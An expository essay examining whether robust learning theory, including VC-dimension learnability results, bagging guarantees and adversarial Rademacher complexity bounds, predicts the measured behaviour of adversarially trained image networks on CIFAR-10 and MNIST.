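# Whether robust learning theory explains the behaviour of practical deep networks

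## Adversarial training and what a theory of it should predict

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a machine learning model give the wrong answer. Researchers have produced such inputs for image classifiers, speech recognisers, question-answering systems and malware detectors, but most of the experiments concern images. Engineers train neural networks on altered inputs and measure how often the trained networks withstand attack. Theorists working on robust learning theory prove how much data, what kind of learner and how large a model are needed to classify correctly when an adversary may alter every input. It is far from obvious that their theorems explain the engineers' measurements.

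The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog, a ship or a truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of the range, a limit usually written as 8/255. A person would still see the same frog. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, includes one network with ordinary training for comparison. That network correctly classifies 94.78% of the test pictures when they are unaltered and 0.0% when they are attacked within the 8/255 limit.

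A linear classifier shows how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every number by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each shift is tiny, but all 3,072 of them lower the total, so their effects add up.

### Robust risk and adversarial training

The threat model is the set Δ of changes that the adversary may make. In the CIFAR-10 case, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is a box:

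Δ = { u : |uᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }, with ε = 8/255.

The largest absolute coordinate of u is its ℓ∞ norm, so this is the ℓ∞ threat model of radius 8/255. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers choose ε small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the box. They also concede that resistance to such changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

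Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is bad. The robust risk is the expected loss on fresh data when the adversary replaces each picture by the worst one in the box:

R(θ) = E [ max L(θ, x + u, y) ],

where the maximum runs over u in Δ and E is the average over pictures drawn from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute that average, because nobody has the whole source. The empirical robust risk takes the n training pictures instead:

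R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max L(θ, xᵢ + u, yᵢ).

*Lecture 13* (Mądry, Lala and colleagues, 2018) defines the robust generalization gap as R(θ) − R̂(θ). If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the gap is robust error on new data minus robust error on training data. In practice, a test set stands in for the new data. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. For example, a network that labels every image "frog" is unaffected by perturbations and has a gap of about zero, but it is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10.

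Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the empirical robust risk small. It is a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations, the form in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem. For a linear classifier the inner maximum has the closed formula given above. For a deep network it has none, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for boxes of this kind even with a single layer. Practitioners therefore search for a bad perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD). Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write out the steps for one picture:

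1. Pick a random starting perturbation u inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. Its sign tells, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss: v = u + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + u, y)).
4. Project back into the box by trimming whatever sticks out: the new u is max(min(v, ε), −ε), coordinate by coordinate.
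5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the last u.

If a colour value's perturbation is at +5, in units of 1/255, and its gradient stays positive, steps of 2 move it to +7 and then to +9, which the projection trims to +8, where it stays. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2. Training then adjusts the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed pictures. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because a descent step that uses the gradient at the worst perturbation then lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

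To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of pictures. The final losses were close together, though they acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist. A longer search does find more errors. The same network scored 87.3% on clean test pictures, 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The leaderboard's entry for that paper is 44.04% under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. As Croce and colleagues point out, every such figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the search may have missed a perturbation that fools the network. The measurements used to judge a theory therefore have their own error, which always overstates the network's robustness.

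### What a guarantee contains

Most theorems in the field are PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees. A learner receives n random examples and returns a classifier, and the theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's error on fresh data is at most a stated amount. The δ, say 1%, allows for an unrepresentative draw of examples.

He and Tao (2020), in *Recent advances in deep learning theory*, give the classical instance, for ordinary error without an adversary. It uses the VC dimension d of a class of classifiers, the largest number of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. With probability 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

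error on fresh data ≤ error on training data + √(2d ln(en/d)/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.01, a class with d = 100 has a penalty of about 0.18, which is informative. With d = 10,000 the penalty is about 1.03. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the second bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds for any classifier, including one that guesses. The known upper limits on the VC dimension of neural networks grow with the number of weights, which runs into the millions for the networks on the leaderboard. Even a bound slightly below 1 is of little use here, because always predicting the same class gives an error of 0.9.

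This is a statement of uniform convergence because it covers "every classifier in the class". *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) defines a uniform convergence bound as a limit, valid with probability 1 − δ, on the largest difference between true and training error over the entire class. Training picks a classifier after looking at the data, so a guarantee for one classifier fixed beforehand does not cover that choice. Theorists therefore seek a guarantee that holds for the whole class at once. Such a bound must be large enough for the worst member of the class, which may be a network that no training run would produce. The robust version has the same form, with the worst-case loss in place of the ordinary one.

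Many bounds for deep networks replace the count of weights by a measure of how sharply the network's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, or the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs.

If the score of the correct class exceeds the next-highest score by m, and this margin has Lipschitz constant K, then no perturbation smaller than m/K can change the answer. K is hard to find. For common networks, an upper bound that is quick to compute is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most its weight matrix can stretch any vector. Twenty layers that can each stretch by a factor of 2 give a product of about a million, even if no real picture is stretched nearly that much. *S2O* (2026) restates and builds on a robust bound by Xiao and colleagues,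 which has the product of the squared spectral norms under its square root.

### The measurements

Robust accuracy on training data can approach 100% while robust accuracy on test data stays far lower. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that fully fitted the CIFAR-10 training set against the adversary but reached 47% robust accuracy on test images. The gap depends strongly on the training recipe, including when training stops. Two RobustBench entries with the same architecture and no extra data have robust test accuracies of 44.04% and 58.04%. More data and larger networks help. Extra data raised the robust test accuracy of the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 from 57.14% to 65.87%, about three points above a smaller network that also had extra data.

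The size of the gap also depends on the dataset. Using the same method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues obtained about 90% robust test accuracy with a small gap. A theory that predicts a large gap for all deep networks would therefore be wrong about MNIST.

### Three grades of prediction

A numerical prediction gives the size of an effect. For the CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues, a theory would have to predict, without using the test set, a gap of about 50 percentage points between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy.

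A ranking prediction gives the order of models. A theory would have to identify which of the two leaderboard networks above scores 58.04%, given the networks and their training data. For ordinary training, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) sets a demanding test of this kind, requiring a quantity computed from the network to rise whenever generalization error rises, in every environment tried and not only on average. None of its 24 candidate measures passed. *Position* (2025) also requires that modest changes to the optimizer or the stopping point barely affect the measure, because they barely affect how well a network generalizes.

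Some theoretical predictions give only the direction of a change. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derives a bound in which a wider threat model makes generalization harder. In its experiments, with ε between 0 and 8/255, the robust generalization gap grows with ε, as the bound predicts. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) predicts a smaller gap for random perturbations than for worst-case ones. On CIFAR-10, the gaps were at most about 8% for clean and randomly perturbed images, compared with 27.2% for adversarial ones.

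Predicting the correct sign is weak evidence for a theory, however. For a fixed network, the robust risk cannot fall when the box gets bigger, because the maximum is then taken over more perturbations, so any theory would predict this. The growth of the gap is less trivial, but theories with quite different mechanisms can predict it.

### True theorems that predict nothing

A proved upper bound can fail to earn even the lowest of these grades, because it only has to stay above the gap and need not move with it. For example, a theorem might give limits of 300 and 200 points for two networks whose gaps are 10 and 50. Both limits are true, but they are too large to be useful as numbers, and they put the networks in the wrong order. If the second network were then trained on more data, its gap might fall to 40 while its limit rose to 250. The theorem would still hold, but it would also get the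 direction of the change wrong.

Some published bounds rise as test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST without an adversary, varying the training set size n. Test error fell roughly as n to the power −0.43, while two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as n to the power 0.68 because the weight norms in their numerators grew with the amount of data. At those rates, ten times the data would cut the error to about 37% of its former value and raise the bounds nearly fivefold. These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. There is a similar mismatch with network size under adversarial training. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained networks of varying depth and width on 1,000 MNIST images and found that the gap did not grow sharply with network size, whereas traditional bounds do.

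Nagarajan and Kolter also prove a stronger result. They construct learning problems in which gradient descent finds classifiers with very small test error, yet any two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even when it covers only the classifiers that gradient descent returns. So a bound can be loose even when it is derived carefully. But the theorem only shows that uniform convergence can fail on constructed problems, and concluding that it fails for a given network on CIFAR-10 requires a separate argument.

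The same caution applies to every theorem of the form "there is a distribution on which learners fail" or "there is a network with this defect". Such a theorem predicts how a particular network will behave only if we add the premise that the network's data or weights resemble the bad case. For example, Schmidt and colleagues prove that for data from two overlapping Gaussians, every learner needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. For data with binary coordinates, they prove that this gap disappears if the classifier rounds each coordinate before using it. Neither theorem establishes which kind of data CIFAR-10 is. For MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white, they argue that the binary model fits. They tested this by adding a rounding step to the network, which sharply reduced the number of examples it needed to be robust.

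Encouraging existence theorems have the same limitation. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove by construction that, when the classes are well separated and the perturbations suitably limited, infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and still generalize robustly. The construction does not show whether adversarial training with PGD finds one of these networks, since that depends on the training algorithm.

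## Learnability theorems for robust classification, applied to neural networks

Learnability theorems establish whether, for a given class of classifiers and threat model, any learning rule can find a nearly optimal robust classifier from a finite number of examples, whatever the data distribution. They also establish whether minimizing the robust training error is such a rule.

### VC dimension and robust learnability

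The answer involves the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, threshold classifiers label a number + if it lies above some threshold and − otherwise. They can give any single number either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers + and the larger −, so their VC dimension is 1. Interval classifiers, which label a number + if it lies between two cut-offs and − otherwise, can label two numbers in all four ways but cannot label three numbers +, −, + in increasing order, so their VC dimension is 2.

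*Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives W + 1 as the exact VC dimension of a network with one input and a single hidden layer of W ReLUs, which are units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. With 100 units, the VC dimension is 101, about a third of the number of weights and biases in the network (301).

Without an adversary, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and it is enough to pick the member with the fewest training errors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked whether this remains true for robust risk. They work with two labels, + and −. A class H is robustly PAC learnable if, for every tolerance η and failure probability δ, there is a number of examples n from which some learning rule achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ,

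R(learned classifier) ≤ (lowest R(h) for h in H) + η.

The same n must suffice for every data distribution. The problem is realizable if some member of H has robust risk zero. A proper learner must return a member of H, while an improper learner may return any function.

Montasser and his co-authors proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for any perturbation set, if the learner may be improper. They also constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even in the realizable case.

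### How minimizing robust training error can fail

For a sample size n, the construction uses 3n pictures whose perturbation sets do not overlap, all with the correct label +. Each classifier in the class labels everything + except n altered pictures, each in the perturbation set of a different original, which it labels −. The class contains one classifier for every choice of n originals, and no two classifiers mislabel the same picture.

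This class has VC dimension 1, because two inputs can both be labelled − only if they are flaws of the same classifier, and then no classifier gives them different labels.

Suppose the data come from 2n of the pictures, chosen at random and given equal probability. Exactly one classifier has all its flaws on the remaining n pictures, so its robust risk is zero. A learner with n examples has seen at most n different pictures. If it minimizes robust training error, it returns a classifier without flaws on those pictures, so all n flaws must lie on unseen pictures. At least half of the unseen pictures belong to the data source, so on average at least n/2 flaws fall on the source's 2n pictures, which makes the robust risk at least 1/4. Other proper learners do no better, because every member of the class has n flaws. Montasser and colleagues state the result as a robust risk above 1/8 with probability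 at least 1/7. They then combine one such class for each n into a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

In this example, the robust training error is zero, and the ordinary test error is also zero because every classifier in the class labels the unaltered pictures correctly. Only an attack on new pictures exposes the flaws. The function that labels everything + would be perfect, but it is not in the class. A majority vote among any three different members is also perfect on these data, because at most one of them mislabels any given altered picture and the other two outvote it.

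The VC dimension does not capture the difficulty of robust learning because it depends on how classifiers can label individual points, whereas robust risk depends on whole perturbation sets. The robust losses, functions that record whether a classifier withstands attack on a given example, have their own VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues show that this dimension can be arbitrarily large even when the classifiers have VC dimension 1. When it is finite, minimizing robust training error works with a number of examples proportional to it.

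### From exponentially many examples to linearly many

The 2019 improper learner also relies on voting. It minimizes robust error on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which builds a vote step by step and gives more weight to the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. It stops when at least five-ninths of the votes are correct at every permitted perturbation of every training example. A small part of the training set determines the final vote, which limits overfitting.

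In the realizable case the learner needs about d · d*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension and d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some input is labelled + by one group and − by the other. For linear classifiers d* is of the same order as d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is about two million for d = 20, so the guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in d.

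Seven years later, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed the exponential. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregation, is an old way of making classifiers vote. His version has four steps:

1. Draw a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1 and keep the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement. This is a bootstrap sample, in which some examples occur several times and others not at all.
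3. Find a member of H with the smallest robust error on the bootstrap sample.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 N times, where N is of the order of d* + ln(1/δ), and classify new inputs by majority vote.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote satisfies

R(vote) ≤ C · (d/n + ln(1/δ)/n),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the threat model or the data.

The proof relies on a vote being harder to attack than a single classifier. An adversary can exploit the isolated flaws of a single classifier, but to defeat a vote it needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the voters. Suppose we fix one perturbation for every picture in advance. Classifying the altered pictures is an ordinary learning problem of VC dimension at most d, so classifiers trained on random samples are rarely wrong about them. This holds for every fixed choice, including the perturbation of each picture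 that fools the largest share of the classifiers. The fraction of pictures with a perturbation that fools half the voters is therefore only of order d/n. Bootstrap samples can replace fresh samples because each omits any given example more than a third of the time, and the omitted example can then serve as a test.

The theorem assumes two labels, independent examples and a realizable problem. It also assumes that step 3 is exact and deterministic, so that the same sample always yields the same classifier. It holds for any perturbation set. If no member of H has zero robust risk, a variant with additional boosting achieves robust risk within about √(d/n), times a logarithmic factor, of the best member's. Montasser regards adversarial training as a heuristic for step 3. Neither PGD nor gradient descent is exact in a deep network, so the guarantee does not carry over directly.

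The number of training runs, instead of the number of examples, now depends on the dual VC dimension. Montasser proves that this dependence is unavoidable for some classes. For these classes, a learner that runs step 3 fewer than d* times can have a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has.

### The numbers for a Wide ResNet

A standard architecture in these experiments is the Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer image network with unusually many channels per layer. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 in *Strength in Numbers*. A layer-by-layer count gives about 36.5 million weights, of which 25.8 million are in seven 3 × 3 × 640 × 640 convolutions near the output.

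If the network's VC dimension d equals its number of weights, about 36.5 million, then d/n is 730 on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. The theorem would then guarantee only an error rate below 730 times a constant, which is vacuous. Reducing d/n to 0.1 would take 365 million pictures, or 7,300 times the size of CIFAR-10. Without the realizability assumption, the bound depends on √(d/n), which is about 27 before constants. The number of voters is just as impractical. Even if the dual VC dimension were only a thousandth of the number of weights, bagging would need about 36,500 training runs, ignoring constants.

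The assumption about d needs care because VC dimension depends on a network's architecture as well as its parameter count. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, for W parameters and L layers, some ReLU network has a VC dimension of at least order W · L · log(W/L), which exceeds the parameter count. They built this network for the proof, using its weights to store the desired labels bit by bit. Their theorem does not show that every architecture of the same size reaches this value, and the one-input network above has a VC dimension well below its parameter count.

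Experiments with random labels lead to the same conclusion without counting weights. In those that He and Tao recount, networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. If a Wide ResNet can fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures under every possible labelling, its VC dimension is at least 50,000 and d/n is at least 1. Success on a few random labellings makes a useful bound unlikely, though it does not prove that the network can fit every labelling.

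Robust learning may need fewer than 365 million pictures, because finite VC dimension is sufficient for it but not necessary. Montasser and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme case. Let H contain every possible classifier, so that its VC dimension is infinite, and let the adversary replace any input with any other. The best robust classifier then gives every input the same label, and if the problem is realizable, a learner needs only one example to choose between the two constant classifiers.

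The linear bound is a poor predictor of how trained networks behave. It gives no usable number, and it can't rank two leaderboard networks that share an architecture and a training set, because they have the same d and n. It correctly implies that more data should help, but it also gets worse as the network grows, whereas Grefenstette and colleagues found that a Wide ResNet with about twice the parameters was three points more robust.

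### What the impossibility result predicts

Adversarial training chooses weights for a fixed architecture, so it is a proper learner for the class of networks with that architecture. One might conclude that the 2019 theorem explains the large gap on CIFAR-10, and both papers encourage this reading. Montasser and colleagues cited the gap that Schmidt and colleagues measured as a hint that proper learning might not be enough, and Montasser wrote in 2026 that the theory mirrors the observation.

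Taken literally, however, the impossibility result cannot apply to networks stored on a computer, because there are finitely many of them. With 32 bits for each of 36.5 million weights, there are at most 2 to the power 1.17 billion. A network whose robust risk exceeds η classifies n random examples correctly under every allowed attack with probability at most (1 − η)ⁿ. Summing this bound over all the networks shows that, in the realizable case and for any threat model, about 8 billion examples are enough for a proper learner to reach a robust risk of at most 0.1, if it minimizes the robust training error exactly. A weaker claim could still hold for real networks, that proper learners need many more examples than improper ones.

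Even that claim assumes that networks trained on photographs resemble the constructed class, which nobody has shown, and there is some evidence against it. No two classifiers in the constructed class share a flaw, but ordinary networks evidently share many. When Grefenstette and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained Wide ResNet with pictures altered to fool two other networks, its accuracy fell from about 94% to 27%. Adversarially trained networks may differ, because they were about 80% accurate on the same pictures, but those pictures were not made to fool adversarially trained networks.

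A large gap on test data is consistent with the theorem but does not confirm it, because too little data would also produce a gap, whether or not the learner was proper. The gap on MNIST is small, so proper learning does not always produce a large one.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it was never meant to predict how one network behaves. Montasser and colleagues study what they call "worst case" learning, where a guarantee must hold for every distribution, so a single bad distribution is enough to refute it. Earlier guarantees for adversarial training relied on uniform convergence of the robust risk, and the 2019 theorem shows that a finite VC dimension is not enough to justify them. This is a good defence of the theorem as mathematics, and theorists can use the theorem to see which proofs not to attempt. But defenders who make this reply also concede that the theorem by itself does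 not explain why a particular network fails on CIFAR-10.

### Do voting networks withstand attack better?

The positive half of the theory suggests that engineers could try combining several robustly trained networks by vote. For a fair test, the combination should be compared with a single network of the same total size, because whether a predictor is improper depends on the class. The average of two networks is not a member of the original class, but it is itself a larger network with two branches. Two papers make roughly this comparison on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares five networks with the smaller ResNet-18 architecture to one ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters than the five combined.

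| Experiment | Networks | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grefenstette and colleagues, 500 PGD steps | One Wide ResNet | 44% |
| | One Wide ResNet of about twice the size | 47% |
| | Two Wide ResNets, trained separately and averaged | 47% |
| | Two Wide ResNets, trained together | 52% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 20 PGD steps | One ResNet-18 | 50.95% |
| | One ResNet-152 | 52.32% |
| | Five ResNet-18s, trained together | 51.73% |
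| | Five ResNet-18s, trained by boosting | 54.42% |

The two separately trained Wide ResNets come closest to bagging. Averaging them raised accuracy three points above that of one network, but so did doubling the size of one network. Grefenstette and colleagues got a larger gain by training two networks together, computing each attack against the average and updating both networks as if they were one. This amounts to proper learning in the class of two-branch networks, so the largest gain came without the improper learning that the theorem calls for. Training together helped much less in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where five networks gained under one point over a single one. The papers differ in architecture, training schedule and attack, and neither explains the discrepancy.

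Boosting gives the theory somewhat better support. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks one after another, each on perturbations that fool the combined vote so far. Together, the networks beat the ResNet-152 by about two percentage points. Some of this gain may come from a new loss function, which alone raised a single ResNet-18 from 50.95% to 51.86%. An older boosting method, whose first network scored 50.97%, still reached 53.28% after five rounds, about one point above the ResNet-152. The comparison matches the models' parameter counts but not necessarily the computation used to train them.

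It is uncertain how well these figures would hold up under stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the ensembles with only 20 steps of PGD, which can overstate robustness. In their own tests of single networks, one training method scored 58.99% under that attack but 44.04% under AutoAttack. They also report that many earlier ensemble defences had failed against stronger attacks, and they broke another one themselves. Grefenstette and colleagues searched more thoroughly for adversarial examples, and their strongest attack reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of four jointly trained networks to 49.7%. The ensemble's best member reached only 43.9% alone, and its worst 23.7%. Combining networks can therefore help considerably, even when the individual networks are poor.

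Bagging itself has been tested outside deep learning. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) combined adversarial training with bagging and boosting of decision trees that detect network intrusions. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 25% for models with adversarial training alone. But the attackers had prepared their inputs against other models and could not adapt them to the vote, so the threat was much weaker than the one in the theorem.

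A limited search found no experiment that tests the 2026 recipe on deep networks. Such an experiment would adversarially train networks on bootstrap samples, combine them by vote, run a strong attack on the vote, and compare the result with a single network given the same computing budget. Bagging would not necessarily beat the single network. The recipe keeps on average about five-eighths of the training set for each voter, and a bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples in the set it is drawn from. On CIFAR-10, each network would therefore learn from roughly 20,000 distinct images instead of 50,000, and the vote would first have to make up for that loss of data.

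## Generalization bounds computed for trained networks

A VC bound is the same for every network with a given architecture, regardless of the weights. Other bounds depend on the weights, so in principle they can be small for a network that training has kept simple. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, however, they are a billion or more. A robust bound below 1 exists, but it applies to networks with random weights and noisy inputs.

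### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

Suppose we toss a coin for each of n training pictures and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and σᵢ = −1 for tails. We then search a class of networks F for the one whose worst-case losses best match the coins, high on the heads and low on the tails. If the class contains a good match for almost every sequence of tosses, its networks can fit nearly anything, and a low robust training error is weak evidence about new pictures. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the average quality of the best match:

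ARC(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ · max L(f, xᵢ + u, yᵢ) ],

where the inner maximum runs over the perturbations u in Δ and E averages over the coin tosses. Without the inner maximum, this is the ordinary Rademacher complexity.

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, restate the guarantee that makes the quantity useful. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every network f in F satisfies

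R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 · ARC(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.02, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on ARC. The best possible match has a loss of 1 on every head and 0 on every tail, which averages to 1/2. An upper limit on ARC is useless once it reaches 1/2, because the guarantee then allows an error of 1.

### How the adversary blocks layer-by-layer proofs

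Without an adversary, theorists can bound the complexity of deep networks by peeling off one layer at a time. The complexity of the class of l-layer networks is at most a constant, times the norm of the last layer, times the complexity of the class of networks with l − 1 layers. Repeating this step reduces the problem to linear classifiers, whose complexity is known. The argument works because both classes are evaluated on the same n pictures.

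An adversary tailors its perturbations to the network, and the worst perturbation for the whole network generally differs from the worst one for the network without its last layer. After one peeling step, the shorter network therefore receives images perturbed to harm the longer one, so the result is not the ARC of the shorter class. For several years researchers avoided this problem. Some studied only linear and two-layer networks, where they could analyse the worst perturbation directly. Others replaced the worst-case loss with a simpler one, such as the loss after a single gradient step, but a bound for the simpler loss does not bound the robust generalization gap.

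Xiao and colleagues solve the problem in two steps. The first compares two networks, f and g, on one picture. Suppose f has a worst-case loss of 0.9, at some perturbation u, and g has a worst-case loss of 0.6, at a different perturbation. The loss of g at u is then at most 0.6, say 0.5. The two worst-case losses differ by 0.3, while the two losses at u differ by 0.4. By the same reasoning, two worst-case losses never differ by more than the ordinary losses differ at one of the two perturbed pictures. Xiao and colleagues call this picture the intermediate adversarial example. It exists for every pair of networks, and it does not have to be computed for the proof to hold.

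The second step holds this picture fixed and changes f into g one layer at a time. A small change in one layer's weights alters the output by at most the product of the size of the change, the other layers' norms, and the size of the picture. A sufficiently fine grid of weights therefore gives a finite list of networks, called a cover, such that every network in the class has nearly the same worst-case losses as one on the list. Dudley's integral, a standard result, converts the length of this list into a limit on ARC.

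This solution makes the bound depend on the number of weights, because the grid needs a separate axis for each one. Proofs without an adversary can avoid this dependence by covering each layer's outputs on the fixed training images instead.

### The bound term by term

For a fully connected network with ReLU activations and several classes, the result is

ARC ≤ 48 · D · (B + ε) · √(P · ln(3l)) · M₁ · M₂ ⋯ M_l / (γ√n).

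- B is the size of the largest training picture, measured in the same norm as the threat model, and ε is the radius of the threat model.
- D corrects for the choice of norm. It is 1 for ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 for CIFAR-10.
- P is the number of weights and l the number of layers.
- Mⱼ is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
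- γ is the margin. The loss is zero only if the correct class beats every other class by at least γ.

Xiao and colleagues also give a shorter form, in which ARC is at most of order (B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁ ⋯ M_l / √n, where h is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer.

They also prove a lower bound of order (B + ε) · M₁ ⋯ M_l / √n for a suitable activation function and dataset. The proof uses a linear network in which each layer multiplies a single number by the full norm Mⱼ and passes it on. The result concerns the network's raw scores, before the loss caps them at 1, so it does not contradict the ceiling of 1/2. It implies that a better proof might remove the factors for depth and width, but no equally general theorem about the scores can remove the product of norms. The product is accurate for a network whose layers all stretch the same direction as far as their norms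 permit, and a uniform bound has to cover that network too.

### The value for VGG networks

To see how the terms behave in practice, Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks of the VGG family, plain stacks of up to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They used 20 steps of PGD within the 8/255 limit for adversarial training and 40 steps for testing. They set each Mⱼ to the trained layer's actual norm, which gives the smallest value the theorem allows for that network.

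They report that the bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹. The plot they cite for this number shows Frobenius norms, so 10⁹ is apparently the size of the norm product and not of the whole bound. In a later experiment, they report larger norms, 1.90 × 10¹² after standard training and 6.01 × 10¹² for the smallest of a series of adversarially trained networks.

The remaining factors loosen the bound further. The usual CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19 has about 20 million weights if each shared convolution weight is counted once, which makes the bound smaller. With this many weights, 50,000 images and pixel values from 0 to 1, the factors other than the norms and the margin multiply to about 110,000. For a norm product of 6.01 × 10¹² and a margin of 1, the bound on ARC is therefore about 7 × 10¹⁷, although ARC cannot exceed 1/2.

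No realistic amount of extra data would bring the bound below 1. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, so reducing a value of 10⁹ at 50,000 images to 1 would take 10¹⁸ times as many images, or 5 × 10²². Reducing the whole bound of 7 × 10¹⁷ to 1 would take more than 10⁴⁰ images. Both figures assume that the norms stay the same as the dataset grows, but in Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments the norms increased.

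A cruder bound comes from counting the possible networks. Networks with 20 million weights of 32 bits each form a finite class, and a guarantee that covers every member adds at most about √(20,000,000 × 32 × ln 2 / (2 × 50,000)), or 67, to the robust training error. This bound is still vacuous, but it is at least ten million times smaller than the norm-based value. Bounds that use the trained weights have so far been larger than this one, which uses no information about the network except its storage format.

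### Whether the gap follows the bound

A bound that is far too large might still be proportional to the gap. Xiao and colleagues concede that the values are too large and explore this possibility. They split the bound into two factors, C and W. C contains the number of images, the network's size, B and ε. W is the product of the norms divided by the margin, so it depends on the outcome of training. Their main example is VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

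| Training | Error measured | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | Robust | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | Robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training consistently produced a larger W, and C is also larger in the adversarial bound than in the standard one. These differences give the order of the three nonzero gaps, 10.45%, 26.34% and 58.90%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that both factors contribute to poor robust generalization.

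The evidence for C is weak. The last two rows of the table describe the same network, which has almost no standard or robust training error. Robust test error can never be lower than standard test error, so the robust gap had to be larger, and any theory would have ordered these two rows correctly.

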